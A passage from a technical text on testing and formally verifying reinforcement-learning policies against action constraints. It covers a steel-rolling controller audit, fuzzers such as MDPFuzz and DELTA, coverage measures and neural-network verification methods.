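The fifth layer uses 207 inputs per controller. For 200 of them, the generator draws each value uniformly from its range, requires the slab to be at least as thick as its target, and calculates a mask that matches the other values. The remaining seven are edge cases:

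- a slab of 10.1 mm with a target of 10.0 mm
- every input at its maximum
- every input at its minimum
- only 0.5 mm left to remove
- a rolling force of −100 newtons, the placeholder that the environment reports before the first pass
- a grain size equal to its target
- a temperature equal to its target

The placeholder force of −100 newtons is physically meaningless, but it is a good test input because every controller receives it at the start of every episode. A generator limited to realistic forces would never produce it.

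On each input, the harness checks that the controller doesn't crash, that it returns the right type of data, that each of its three outputs is within range, and that the mask permits the chosen reduction. These six basic checks add up to 1,242 per controller, and the harness also checks the rules that Z3 couldn't settle. The harness calls the controller directly, so these checks apply to the raw action.

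### What the audit found

Z3 proved the three safety specifications for all 174 controllers, but the proofs depend mostly on the mask. According to Siboni and colleagues, the method replaces the 501-entry mask with the largest permitted level and shows that any action within the mask satisfies the rule. The mask excludes any action below zero, above the mill's limit, or above the amount left to remove, so the three rules follow from its definition whichever permitted action the controller chooses.

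The proofs therefore guarantee that the executed action satisfies the constraints, provided that the mask is correct and the evaluator enforces it. This guarantee would also hold for a neural policy behind the same mask, although the rest of the formal audit would not apply. The evidence on whether a controller respects the mask without enforcement comes from the 207 test inputs.

The specifications set no limit on force or torque, so the best controller's excesses in both had no effect on its audit.

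In the randomized tests, 13 controllers broke the thickness rule by removing less from a thicker slab than from a thinner one with all other inputs equal. The catalogue lists this as a warning because the smaller reduction is still permitted. The violation suggests a mistake in the controller's logic, since a slab further from its target normally needs more rolling.

Controllers with higher rewards tended to have slightly more warnings, with a rank correlation of 0.16 (0 means no relationship and 1 means an identical ordering). Choosing controllers by reward alone would therefore not have avoided the warnings. Checking for them was quick, with a median audit time of 0.05 seconds.

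### The violation that 207 inputs missed

The best controller passed for all 207 inputs, but it breaks the thickness rule too. It removes 2.0 mm at a thickness of 7.00 mm but only 0.7 mm at 7.05 mm.

The published excerpt of its code suggests a cause. The controller chooses between several formulas, depending on how much thickness remains and how large the grains are. When the grains are already small enough, one branch asks for a gentle reduction of

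$$h\,(1 - e^{-0.1})$$

which is about 9.5% of the thickness. At 7.05 mm this gives 0.67 mm, or 0.7 mm after rounding. The controller probably switches to this branch somewhere between 7.00 and 7.05 mm.

To find such a fault, a random test has to draw two thicknesses on opposite sides of the switch, with the other nine inputs set so that the controller uses those two branches. Most pairs of slabs won't reveal it. If the second slab were 60 mm thick, even the gentle branch would output 5.7 mm, and the rule would hold. Zero failures in 200 random draws only bounds the failure rate at about 1.5%, and a fault this narrow could easily occur less often than that.

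A better generator for this rule would draw one slab and then make the second only 0.05 or 0.1 mm thicker. Such pairs are much more likely to expose a sudden drop. They would also test the last rule in the catalogue, since a fall of 1.3 mm after a change of 0.05 mm looks like the kind of jump that rule forbids.

An earlier version of the paper reported that Z3 had proved the thickness rule for every valid input to this controller. The pair at 7.00 and 7.05 mm is a counterexample to that result.

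### Errors in the audit itself

Siboni and colleagues found several defects in their own harness, two of which caused false alarms. The first made masks one entry too short, and the audit wrongly flagged 11 controllers as a result. A controller that tries to read the missing entry can crash in the test, although the entry exists in the real environment. The second produced masks that allowed a value of zero, and the audit wrongly flagged 11 more controllers. Waiting times, for example, start at 1 second, so a controller that picks the lowest value the mask permits obeys the mask but fails the range check.

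Together, the two defects affected 22 controllers, more than the 13 that broke the thickness rule in the tests. Neither defect is specific to programs written by a language model. A neural policy given the same masks could fail for the same reasons, or act on a misaligned mask without any error message. A simple precaution is to take a few hundred states from the real environment, build a mask for each with the harness, and check that it exactly matches the environment's own mask.

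The third and more serious defect was in the translator that converted controllers into formulas. Z3 proved statements about formulas that didn't match the code, and the refuted proof for the best controller was presumably one of these.

The paper describes one way in which a translator can go wrong. Suppose a controller contains this code:

```python
if remaining < 0.1:
    reduction = 0
else:
    reduction = levels[np.argmin(errors)]
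```

A translator that doesn't support `np.argmin` can convert only the first branch. If it then treats `reduction = 0` as the result in every case, Z3 will prove that a thicker slab never gets a smaller reduction, because zero is never smaller than zero. That proof applies to a program that always returns zero, not to this one. The safe response is to discard the value, mark the output as untranslatable and leave the rule to the randomized tests.

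Somebody usually discovers a false alarm by investigating the failure and finding nothing wrong with the controller, but nobody has a reason to investigate a false proof. A false proof can also prevent the randomized tests that might have exposed it, since this audit runs them on a rule only when Z3 can't settle it.

Tools for checking neural networks have had similar bugs. *SoundnessBench* (2024) tests such tools on 26 networks with 206 planted counterexamples. The networks were trained to give wrong answers at the planted points and correct answers at most other inputs, so that ordinary searches wouldn't find the errors. The benchmark exposed bugs in three established verifiers (α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT). *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) includes a set of problems built on the same idea. Every problem has a counterexample,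 so a verifier that reports a proof probably has a bug.

A tester can apply this idea to a much smaller harness by writing a few policies that deliberately break each rule and checking that the harness catches them. For the thickness rule, one such policy could remove 2.0 mm from any slab up to 7.00 mm thick and 0.7 mm from anything thicker. A policy that breaks the rule only in a narrow band is more informative than one that breaks it everywhere, because it also tests whether the generator produces slabs in that band.

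### The safe controller that stalled

Siboni and colleagues also simulated the controllers on 42 jobs outside the conditions used in the search, such as thicker slabs, thinner targets and mills with unusual limits. On 5 of them, the best controller stalled before the slab reached its target. It still satisfied all three safety specifications, because a slab can't end up too thin once rolling stops.

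The average return over all jobs hides the best controller's poor results on thin targets. Over all 42 jobs, it averaged 41.8, compared with 37.2 for the simple hand-written controller. On the six jobs with targets of 2 to 4 mm, it averaged −17.2, compared with 33.1 for the hand-written one. Each pass deducts 5 points, so an episode that uses all 25 passes loses 125 points before any bonuses.

The gentle branch probably explains this. Below a thickness of about 10 mm, 9.5% of the slab's thickness rounds to less than 1 mm, and the simulator executes such a request as an empty pass. The slab stays the same thickness, so the controller may make nearly the same request on the next pass. This continues until the episode ends, unless a change in temperature or grain size moves the controller into another branch.

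The missing rule is a progress property, and it fits on one line. With levels of 0.1 mm, it could be:

```python
assert max_permitted_level < 10 or chosen_level >= 10
```

Whenever the mask permits a reduction of at least 1 mm, the controller must request at least 1 mm. The controller fails this test at 7.05 mm, where it requests only 0.7 mm. It could remove 2.0 mm at 7.00 mm, so the target there was no higher than 5 mm, and the mask must also permit 2.0 mm at 7.05 mm. The 0.7 mm request is therefore an empty pass made when a useful reduction was still possible.

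The assertion may be slightly too strict, since a controller could use an empty pass to give the slab more time to cool. If engineers accept that, the test could instead allow one empty pass but not three in a row, although it would then have to run the simulator.

Adding the assertion to the existing tests would probably not have been enough, because the 207 inputs rarely reach states where a stall could occur. Under uniform draws, about 1.2% of slabs are thinner than 10 mm, and about 2% have grains at or below the target size. If a stall requires both conditions, 200 draws have only about a 5% chance of including a suitable slab. The seven edge cases add little. Three of them leave less than 1 mm to remove, so every permitted reduction is an empty pass and the assertion has nothing to check.

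The generator's ranges are another limitation. The generator drew targets from 5 to 15 mm, so it could never produce the 2 to 4 mm targets on which the best controller did so badly. It also drew mill limits only up to 50 mm, and when the simulated limit rose to 60 mm, controllers from one of the search runs crashed because they tried to read past the end of the 501-entry mask.

Checking the assertion at every pass of a simulated job would work better than sampling more states uniformly. A controller that stalls stays in the faulty region for many passes, so a single episode on one of the five jobs would give the test many chances to catch the stall.

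## Guided search for failures and what it covers

The steel-rolling audit drew its 200 random inputs independently, so a near miss on one input did not affect the choice of the next. Guided search instead measures how close the policy came to failing on each test and builds later tests from the most promising earlier ones. Many guided-search programs are fuzzers, tools that look for bugs by repeatedly altering a program's inputs.

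### The search loop

Most guided searches repeat the same steps:

1. Seed: generate some starting states and store them in a pool.
2. Mutate: pick a state from the pool and change it slightly.
3. Run: give the new state to the policy, for one action or a whole episode.
4. Score: measure how close the policy came to failing.
5. Keep: record the state if the policy failed, add it to the pool if its score is good enough, and return to step 2.

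For an action constraint, the distance between the action and its limit can serve as the score. If the permitted range runs from $l$ to $h$, the score for an action $a$ is

$$m = \max(a - h,\ l - a)$$

A positive score means the action is forbidden, and a negative score close to zero means it is nearly forbidden. With the driving policy's range of −3 to 2, an acceleration of 1.6 scores −0.4 and one of 2.3 scores 0.3. When the limit depends on the state, the score uses the limit for that state. At a gap of 10 metres the cap is 0.5, so an acceleration of 0.45 scores −0.05 and is a better starting point for the search than 1.6 on an open road. For discrete actions, the tester can calculate the score by subtracting the network's highest output for a permitted action from its highest output for a forbidden one.

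The search has to use the raw action, because a clipped action never scores above zero.

The driving policy's earlier fault shows how much a score can help. The policy exceeded its limit only when all three inputs were in the top tenth of their ranges. Suppose that its acceleration builds up gradually towards that region, as in

$$a = 1.1 + \min(x_1, x_2, x_3)$$

where each $x$ is an input rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A simple search starts from one random state, redraws one randomly chosen input at each step, and keeps the change only if the score rises. Each input has a 0.9 chance of starting outside the top tenth, and it then needs ten redraws on average to land there. Only a redraw of the smallest input can raise the score, and the search picks that input a third of the time. The average number of steps is therefore

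$$3 \times 0.9 \times 10 \times 3 = 81$$

Uniform sampling needs about 1,000 draws on average to find the same fault.

The search loses this advantage if the policy's output does not rise as the inputs approach the faulty region. If the policy outputs 1.0 everywhere outside that region and 2.5 inside it, the score is −1 in every permitted state, and redrawing one input cannot raise it unless the other two are already in the top tenth. The search would therefore never find the fault from about 97% of starting states. A neural network's output usually changes more gradually, but it can change steeply within a narrow band, so it is sensible to run uniform draws alongside a guided search.

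Uniform draws are also needed to estimate a violation rate. A guided search collects states near failures, so the share of its tests that fail is a poor estimate of how often the policy fails elsewhere.

### What guides each method

Property-directed falsification scores inputs directly from the rule being tested. *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing* (Das and Mohalik, 2021) describes a small example network with two inputs, $x_1$ between 4 and 6 and $x_2$ between 1 and 5, whose output must stay below 15. To break this rule, the program searches for inputs that make the output as large as possible. Its first three samples are (4, 2), (6, 4) and (5, 4), with outputs of 8, 14 and 13. It keeps (6, 4) as the best, randomly chooses $x_1$ as the input to narrow, and excludes the $x_1$ values of the two worse samples, which leaves only $x_1 = 6$. A later sample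 at (6, 5) gives 16, which breaks the rule and is therefore a counterexample.

Narrowing the search range saves samples, but it can discard the only region that contains a violation. If the search finds nothing, the property may still be false.

MDPFuzz (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2021) searches for episodes that end in failure by changing only the starting state and then letting the policy run. For each state in its pool, it also runs the policy from a slightly altered copy. The resulting change in total reward is the state's sensitivity, and MDPFuzz picks states for mutation in proportion to it. It keeps a mutated state if the policy earned less reward from it than from the original, or if the episode passed through unfamiliar states.

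STARLA, by Zolfagharian and colleagues, also searches for failing episodes. It uses machine-learning models to predict which episodes will contain a fault and steers the search towards those, according to *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026).

*Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler, Cano and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for finding dangerous situations without running the policy. A program explores the video game Super Mario Bros. by trying one action after another. When it loses a life, it goes back to an earlier state and tries a different action, until it reaches the end of the level. Boundary states are states on the successful route where a wrong choice led only to dead ends. To test a policy, the program replays the route up to a boundary state and then lets the policy play the next 40 steps.

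Tappler and colleagues ran each test ten times on policies trained with different sets of moves. A policy that could only run fast or jump to the right failed about 10% of the tests at boundary states, while the policy with the most moves failed about 38%. Tests that started slightly before or after the boundary states found failures at two points where the basic tests had found none. Across all the policies, training stages and test suites, failure frequency and average reward had a correlation of −0.7. Reward was a moderately good indicator of safety here, unlike in the steel-rolling study.

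A tester could adapt this method to action constraints by searching a successful route for states where the constraints permit some actions and forbid others. The tester could use the same states to test every policy trained on the task. These tests would still miss faults far from the route.

Reward often gives a search little guidance when the policy is good. In CartPole, every successful episode earns the same reward, so an episode in which the pole nearly fell scores as well as one in which it stayed upright throughout. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) uses the difficulty of the task instead. The tester marks the hardest value of each setting in advance, such as a high initial speed for CartPole or a large number of vehicles for a driving simulator. The paper's method, Prior Random Testing, favours these values and spreads the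 remaining tests as far apart as possible. If a setting runs from 0 to 1 and earlier tests used 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, the most isolated choice is 1, which is 0.3 from the nearest earlier test, while 0.5, the midpoint of the largest gap, is only 0.2 away.

In experiments, Prior Random Testing cut the effort of finding a first failure by more than half compared with random testing. The method relies on the tester's judgment of which tests are difficult, but a policy can pass a test judged hard and fail one judged easier, so the method also spreads its tests out. For an action constraint, the distance to the limit can guide the search even when every episode earns the same reward, because one policy might brake at −2.9 and another at −1.

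### When a failure is the policy's fault

A crash doesn't always reveal a fault in the policy. If a test places a car two metres from a wall at 30 metres per second, every policy will crash. Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues, in *Debugging a Policy*, therefore count a state as a bug only if another policy would do better there. Let $V^{\pi}(s)$ be the result that policy $\pi$ achieves from state $s$, and $V^*(s)$ the best result that any policy could achieve. The state is a bug if

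$$|V^{\pi}(s) - V^*(s)| > 0$$

If the result is 1 when the policy avoids a failure and 0 when it doesn't, this definition includes only avoidable failures.

$V^*(s)$ is usually unknown, and finding it can be as hard as solving the task perfectly. Steinmetz and colleagues show that estimates of it don't remove this difficulty. Suppose that a policy completes a task at a cost of 12, and an optimistic estimate puts the lowest possible cost at 8. The gap doesn't confirm a bug, because a cost of 8 may be unachievable. Finding an actual plan with a cost of 10 does confirm one, and it shows that the policy's cost is at least 2 above the minimum.

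Several test methods run another policy to check whether a failure was avoidable. Kang and colleagues count a failure only if a second, independently trained policy succeeds from the same starting state. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* similarly requires at least one policy from a set to pass. These checks are cautious because they discard an avoidable failure whenever the comparison policies also fail.

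*Learning from the Test* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents DELTA, a tool that trains its own comparison policy, called a challenger. DELTA first fuzzes the original policy for crashes and stores every state, action and reward, then trains the challenger on these records without running the environment again. In a second search, it runs both policies from the same starting states and reports a fault whenever the challenger earns more reward. The search chooses which states to keep partly by how novel the episodes are and how much the two policies differ. DELTA found an average of 2,518 such faults per environment across five environments.

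If the reward doesn't penalize violations of an action constraint, a challenger could earn more by breaking it, and DELTA would then report a fault in the policy that obeyed it. A tester with strict constraints should exclude any case in which the challenger chose a forbidden action.

Another solution is to compare the policy's behavior in two related states. *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs* (Eniser, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a framework called π-fuzz, which creates pairs of states in which one is an easier version of the other, for example with an obstacle removed. Any solution to the harder state also works in the easier one. If the policy avoids a crash in the harder state but crashes in the easier one, the crash was avoidable. The tester can establish this without knowing the best action in either state.

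When the environment is random, Eniser and colleagues run the policy $N$ times on each state and report a bug if the easier state gives a lower reward in every pair of runs. If the two states are equally easy for the policy, the probability of this happening by chance is at most $0.5^N$, or about 3% for five runs. Their pools contain 500 or 1,000 pairs, so five runs could produce up to about 31 false alarms in a pool of 1,000. Ten runs would reduce this to about one.

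Avoidability is much simpler to establish for action constraints, because a forbidden action is avoidable whenever the state has at least one permitted action. The property's precondition already requires such an action, so the test needs no second policy or simulator.

Planning matters again when a permitted action leads to a state with no permitted action. Suppose the robot, which can't reverse, enters a narrow passage and ends up with obstacles ahead and on both sides. Every move is now forbidden, so the policy isn't at fault for its choice in that state. It may be at fault for entering the passage, but only if another route was available.

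Steinmetz and colleagues judge whole runs because judging each action separately can miss faults. In one of their examples, a policy moves back and forth between two states forever, although each move could be part of a successful plan. The elevator that keeps opening and closing its door has the same problem. For a rule about single actions, however, checking each action separately is what the rule requires, and a failure identifies the state and action at fault.

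### Five fuzzers against random testing

Kang and colleagues compared five fuzzers with random testing on the same trained neural policies, giving each method 12 hours per environment and repeating every experiment five times. In MountainCar, a weak car must build up speed to climb a hill within 200 steps. In BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot must walk for 300 steps without falling. In CARLA, a driving simulator, a car must reach its destination within 200 steps without a collision. Running out of time in MountainCar or CARLA also counts as a failure. The policies did fairly well in preliminary random tests, failing in 1.1%, 1.6% and 7.2% of them, respectively.

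The version of MDPFuzz in this comparison includes changes made after a replication study. CureFuzz favours episodes whose states a second network predicts poorly, which suggests the states are new. G-Model uses a diffusion model (the kind of network behind many image generators) to produce unusual test inputs. SeqDivFuzz stops episodes early if they resemble previous ones, and QDFuzz searches for failures with different kinds of behaviour. The table gives the average number of unique crashes that passed the second policy's check.

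| Method | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 5,731 | 8,026 | 157 |
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 | 11,945 | 291 |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 | 7,330 | 195 |
| G-Model | 1,210 | 1,050 | 188 |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 | 1,000 | 140 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 | 97 | 77 |

MDPFuzz found the most failures on average in every environment, but its lead over random testing varied greatly. The lead was about 2% in MountainCar, roughly the same as the variation between runs, and 49% in BipedalWalker, a clear improvement. In CARLA, MDPFuzz averaged 85% more crashes than random testing, but its standard deviation was about 160 crashes. A run one standard deviation below its average would find about 131, fewer than random testing's average.

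Random testing beat the other four fuzzers in both MountainCar and BipedalWalker. CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz discard many starting states and ran out of them early, within four hours in MountainCar and eight in BipedalWalker. In CARLA, which has many more settings to vary, QDFuzz and G-Model outperformed random testing.

Random testing ran more tests than MDPFuzz in all three environments, so speed can't explain why MDPFuzz found more crashes, although Kang and colleagues attribute its success largely to speed. In BipedalWalker, random testing ran about 445,000 tests and MDPFuzz about 359,000. MDPFuzz found more crashes because 3.3% of its tests produced one, compared with 1.8% for random testing. QDFuzz had an even higher rate, 5.6%, but ran only about 132,000 tests, so it found fewer crashes in total than either. A guided search is worthwhile only if its higher crash rate makes up for the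 time it spends on guidance.

The number of crashes is also a poor measure of how many different problems a method has found. Two crashes count as unique if they differ in either starting state or path, so a thousand nearly identical crashes can all count as unique. Kang and colleagues therefore grouped crashes with similar behaviour into clusters. In CARLA, MDPFuzz's crashes formed an average of 2.0 clusters, the lowest in the study. Random testing found about half as many crashes, but they formed 6.2 clusters, and G-Model's formed 10.4. In BipedalWalker, QDFuzz and random testing had the most varied crashes, with 16.4 and 15.8 clusters, compared with 13.0 for MDPFuzz.

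The starting states that led to crashes hardly overlapped between methods. Kang and colleagues conclude that the methods explore different regions and that testers should combine them. The advice is reasonable, but the clusters support it better than the low overlap does, because two methods could find the same weakness from slightly different starting states without having any state in common.

### Crashes and forbidden actions

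The comparison counted crashes, so it doesn't show how often these policies would break an action constraint or which fuzzer would find the most violations. The MountainCar policy chooses from a short list of pushes, all permitted in every state, so none of its crashes involved a forbidden action. Conversely, a driving policy could exceed its acceleration limit at every step on an empty road and never crash.

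Das and Mohalik's main experiment comes closer, because it tests a network's output directly. They used 45 neural networks from ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each network receives five readings, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and scores five options: a weak or strong turn to either side, or "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed. The network recommends the option with the lowest score.

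Two of the ten properties cover situations with another aircraft close ahead, where the network must not recommend "clear of conflict". The search found violations in only three of the 45 networks. Another property forbids recommending a strong turn over a very wide range of distances, angles and speeds, and the single network tested violated it. A fourth property failed on 43 of the 45 networks, but it requires only that "clear of conflict" not have the highest score, so a violation doesn't mean that the network recommended the wrong option.

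Das and Mohalik report that their search found a counterexample in every case where a tool that checks all inputs determined that one existed. In one case, the search took half a second and the tool took 50 seconds. This is good evidence that guided search works for checking output limits, but the networks were small, with five inputs and 300 hidden neurons. The results are counts of networks with at least one violation, so they don't give a violation rate.

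Crash fuzzers can be adapted to action constraints by changing the score and the oracle. The program would record the largest value of $m$ during the episode instead of total reward, and report a failure whenever that value was above zero. If the rule concerns one action and the generator produces possible states, the program can skip the episode and call the policy directly on each generated state. This saves time, because random testing in CARLA ran about 2,400 episodes in 12 hours, or one every 18 seconds, while a single call to a small policy network typically takes a few milliseconds or less.

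### What coverage measures

Coverage is how much of something a set of tests has exercised. In ordinary software, it often means the share of a program's lines that ran at least once. This measure is of little use for a neural policy, because nearly the same code runs for every input. Testers use several other measures.

| Measure | Meaning of 100% coverage |
|---|---|
| Input space | The tests include a state from every cell of a grid over the inputs |
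| Visited states | The test episodes pass through every group of similar states |
| Neurons | Every neuron is active in at least one test |
| Assertion outcomes | Every precondition holds at least once, and every part of each rule decides at least one test |
| Seeded faults | The tests catch every fault that the tester planted |

These measures can disagree completely, so a figure such as "95% coverage" means little unless it states what the tests covered.

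Input-space coverage becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. If the tester divides each input's range into ten parts, three inputs give 1,000 cells and ten inputs give 10 billion. The steel-rolling audit's 207 tests could cover at most 207 of those 10 billion cells. The success of Prior Random Testing suggests that spreading tests out is useful, but the method also favours difficult settings, so its results don't show how much the spreading contributed. Varied inputs also don't guarantee varied failures. In BipedalWalker, SeqDivFuzz's crashes came from the most varied inputs, with an average of 8.0 clusters, but they formed only 2.0 clusters of behaviour.

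MDPFuzz was designed to use coverage of visited states. For an episode with states $s_0$ to $s_{M-1}$, it calculates

$$d = p(s_0) \prod_{t=0}^{M-2} \frac{p(s_t, s_{t+1})}{p(s_t)}$$

where $p$ estimates how common a state, or a pair of consecutive states, has been in earlier tests. A low value means that the episode was unusual, so the program keeps its starting state. Pang and colleagues reported that MDPFuzz found more faults with this measure than without it.

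Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, reached the opposite conclusion and found serious bugs in the original code. In one task with cooperating agents, the program stored references to its starting states instead of copies. The states changed as each episode ran, so the pool filled with states in which the task was already over. In BipedalWalker, about 20% of mutations changed nothing. The code also calculated coverage differently from the formula in the paper.

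Mazouni and Gotlieb rewrote MDPFuzz, added three tasks to the original four, and tried different settings for the coverage measure. In most cases the version without coverage found more faults. This result is the strongest evidence here against using state coverage to find faults. Calculating coverage takes time, and the policy is not necessarily close to failing in an unusual episode. Kang and colleagues used the updated MDPFuzz because of this replication, so its good results in their comparison don't support the original coverage measure. They also suggest that SeqDivFuzz found few crashes because it relied mainly on state coverage.

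Neuron coverage applies the idea of line coverage to the network. In 2020, Harel-Canada and colleagues questioned whether it was a meaningful measure for testing neural networks, and Trujillo and colleagues examined its suitability for deep reinforcement learning. Tappler and colleagues cited both papers in 2022 when they called for more research, and based their own tests on boundary states and combinations of actions. None of the five fuzzers in the 2026 comparison uses neuron coverage to guide its search.

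Tests can reach full neuron coverage and still miss a violation. Suppose a policy adds the outputs of two neurons, each between 0 and 1.5, and the action must not exceed 2. One test activates only the first neuron, another activates only the second, and each gives an action of 1.5. Both tests pass and both neurons have been active, but a state that fully activates both neurons would give an action of 3.

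Coverage of assertion outcomes is most useful for finding tests that check nothing. The driving policy's cap is $\min(2,\ g/20)$, so tests that use only gaps above 40 metres never check the part that depends on the gap. Three of the seven edge cases in the steel-rolling audit would likewise have left a progress assertion with nothing to check. A low score shows that the tests leave something unchecked, but a high score doesn't mean they would find a rare fault, because a single test is enough to cover each part of the cap and that test could be far from any violation.

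Adding errors to code on purpose is the most direct way to measure whether tests can detect them. In mutation testing, a program makes many copies of the code, each with one small deliberate error, such as a plus sign changed to a minus. The mutation score is the share of these copies that fail at least one test. *Formal Specification and Testing for Reinforcement Learning* (Varshosaz, Ghaffari and colleagues, 2023) used this method to evaluate a property-based test harness. For three quarters of the agents, the tests caught 90% of the faulty copies. General tests, which apply to any problem written with the paper's library, caught almost half of all the faulty copies without extra work by the programmer.

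Their harness tests learning code, including SARSA and Q-learning, rather than trained policies. Correct learning code can still produce a policy that chooses forbidden actions, for the reasons described in earlier sections, so the 90% figure doesn't apply to tests of a policy's actions.

Mutation testing is also harder to interpret for a trained network. A small random change to one weight often leaves every action within its limits, so a test that passes the altered policy may be giving the correct result. Planted violations, like the deliberately faulty steel-rolling policy suggested earlier, are more informative, especially if they vary in size. A tester could make 20 copies of the driving policy, each accelerating at 2.5 in a different band of speeds and gaps. If the harness catches all the bands 10 metres wide but only a quarter of those 1 metre wide, the tester has learned roughly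 how small a fault the harness can find. Real faults may have other shapes, so some bands should depend on several inputs at once.

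## Checking every state in a region

Random and guided tests can both miss a narrow enough band of states where the policy breaks the rule. Formal verification can rule out such a band by proving that no state in a chosen region leads to a forbidden action. It is worth considering when a single violation would be unacceptable, the rule concerns one action at a time, and the network is small. It usually takes much more computation than testing, and a violation found in the region makes the proof impossible, so a tester should run the tests first.

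The tester defines a region $X$ of states and a set $Y$ of forbidden outputs. For a policy $f$, the verifier must then settle whether

$$\exists x \in X:\ f(x) \in Y$$

which means that at least one state in the region produces a forbidden output. In their 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues call this step-wise verification, because it examines one decision and ignores what happens afterwards. For the robot with an obstacle directly ahead, $X$ could contain every set of readings that sensor noise might produce in that position, and $Y$ every output that gives forward the highest score. The verifier needs no model of the environment.

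### Solvers and output bounds

Most verifiers work best on networks built from ReLU neurons. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs to get a number $z$ and outputs $\max(0, z)$, which is 0 if $z$ is negative and $z$ otherwise.

A solver searches for a counterexample by working through these cases. Once it has fixed the case for every neuron, the whole network becomes a linear formula, which is easy to check. The number of combinations doubles with each neuron, so the 300 hidden neurons of an ACAS Xu aircraft network have $2^{300}$, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Solvers can discard most combinations in large groups, but the problem is NP-hard, so every known method can take exponential time in the worst case. Any solution the solver finds is a counterexample that an engineer can run and inspect. If the solver shows that none exists, the rule holds throughout the region.

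Reachability analysis instead starts with the range of each input and calculates a range for each layer in turn, up to the output. The final range includes every output that the network can produce in the region, and often some that it can't. If the range contains no forbidden output, the rule holds. If it contains only forbidden outputs, the policy breaks the rule in every state of the region. If it contains both kinds, the result is undecided.

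### An interval calculation by hand

Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, use an example small enough to work through on paper. A network steers an unmanned aircraft, based on the distance $x$ to another aircraft (from 4 to 6) and that aircraft's angle of approach $y$ (from 1 to 5). It has two hidden neurons, and the steering angle $a$ is the difference between them:

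$$h_1 = \max(0,\ 2x + 3y), \quad h_2 = \max(0,\ x + y), \quad a = h_1 - h_2$$

The smallest value of $h_1$ is $2 \times 4 + 3 \times 1 = 11$ and the largest is $2 \times 6 + 3 \times 5 = 27$. By the same method, $h_2$ lies between 5 and 11. The smallest possible difference is therefore $11 - 11 = 0$, and the largest is $27 - 5 = 22$.

If the steering angle must not exceed 25, this calculation proves that the constraint holds for every combination of distance and angle in the region, although it used only the ends of the ranges.

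If the limit is 20, as in the original example, the range from 0 to 22 doesn't show whether the angle can exceed it. An angle of 22 would require both $h_1 = 27$, which happens only at $x = 6$ and $y = 5$, and $h_2 = 5$, which happens only at $x = 4$ and $y = 1$. No state satisfies both, but the calculation missed this because it bounded each neuron separately, ignoring that they share inputs. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) explains that interval arithmetic usually gives very loose bounds for this reason.

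One remedy is to carry formulas through the network instead of numbers. Both sums are positive everywhere in the region, so ReLU leaves them unchanged and

$$a = (2x + 3y) - (x + y) = x + 2y$$

This lies between 6 and 16, which proves that the limit of 20 holds. Another remedy is to split the region. With $y$ from 1 to 3, the original method gives a range of 2 to 16, and with $y$ from 3 to 5, it gives 6 to 20. Neither range exceeds 20, so the limit holds in the whole region.

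In larger networks, some neurons switch between their two cases inside the region, so a single formula is no longer exact. Verifiers combine formulas with splitting, and the number of pieces can grow exponentially. On one ACAS Xu property, Wang and colleagues' program, which takes this approach, finished within 4 hours, while an older solver had no answer after 5 days.

An undecided result is not evidence of a violation or of safety. With a limit of 15, the first calculation would still give 0 to 22, but this time the rule is false because $x = 6$ and $y = 5$ give 16. Das and Mohalik's search found this violation by sampling.

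### How much of the region fails

A verifier's yes or no doesn't distinguish a policy that fails in one tiny corner from one that fails almost everywhere. The violation measure does, by giving the share of the region in which the property fails:

$$V = \frac{|\{x \in X : f(x) \in Y\}|}{|X|}$$

The bars stand for the number of points on a fine grid, or for volume if the inputs are continuous.

*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) calculates the measure exactly by splitting the region into pieces. The program runs a verifier twice on each piece, first to look for a state that breaks the rule and then for one that satisfies it. If only one kind exists, the piece is settled. Otherwise, the program cuts the piece in half and repeats both searches. In the paper's example, a network has two inputs between 0 and 1, and the rule is that its output must not be negative.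 A grid with steps of 0.01 has 10,201 points, of which 8,951 break the rule, so the measure is 87.7%.

This calculation quickly becomes impractical. For networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 neurons, it took 3.3 to 3.9 hours. With five inputs, it didn't finish within 24 hours. The paper therefore proposes an approximate method, CountingProVe. It keeps narrowing the region at random until it can count the remaining violations exactly, then scales the count back up. For one ACAS Xu network, CountingProVe took four hours to place the measure between 2.35% and 5.22%, with at least 99% confidence.

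Ordinary sampling can do better. If the true measure is about 3%, 10,000 independent uniform draws give a 99% confidence interval less than one percentage point wide. Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*, compared sampling with a formal calculation on ten robot-navigation policies from different stages of training. Averaged over three rules, such as "if there is an obstacle close in front, do not go forward", the results were:

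| Method | Mean violation measure | Mean computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Formal calculation | 76.53% | 2 minutes 37 seconds |
| 100 samples | 76.00% | 0.053 seconds |
| 1,000 samples | 76.13% | 0.056 seconds |
| 10,000 samples | 76.17% | 0.060 seconds |

Verification is therefore hard to justify for estimating the share of a region that violates the constraint when that share is large. However, it can prove that the share is zero, whereas 10,000 passing random samples are still consistent with a share of up to 0.03% at 95% confidence.

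Testers can also use sampling to map where a policy complies. ε-ProVe, the method in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023), divides the region into boxes and uses samples to label them safe or unsafe. To guarantee with probability $\alpha$ that at least a share $R$ of the states labelled safe really are safe, it needs

$$n \ge \log_R\left(1 - \alpha^{1/m}\right)$$

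samples per box, where $m$ is the largest number of boxes with either label. For a single box with $R = 0.99$ and $\alpha = 0.95$, this gives 299, the number of runs needed earlier to detect a violation rate of 1%. For 1,000 boxes it gives 983, because there are more chances for a bad box to pass by luck.

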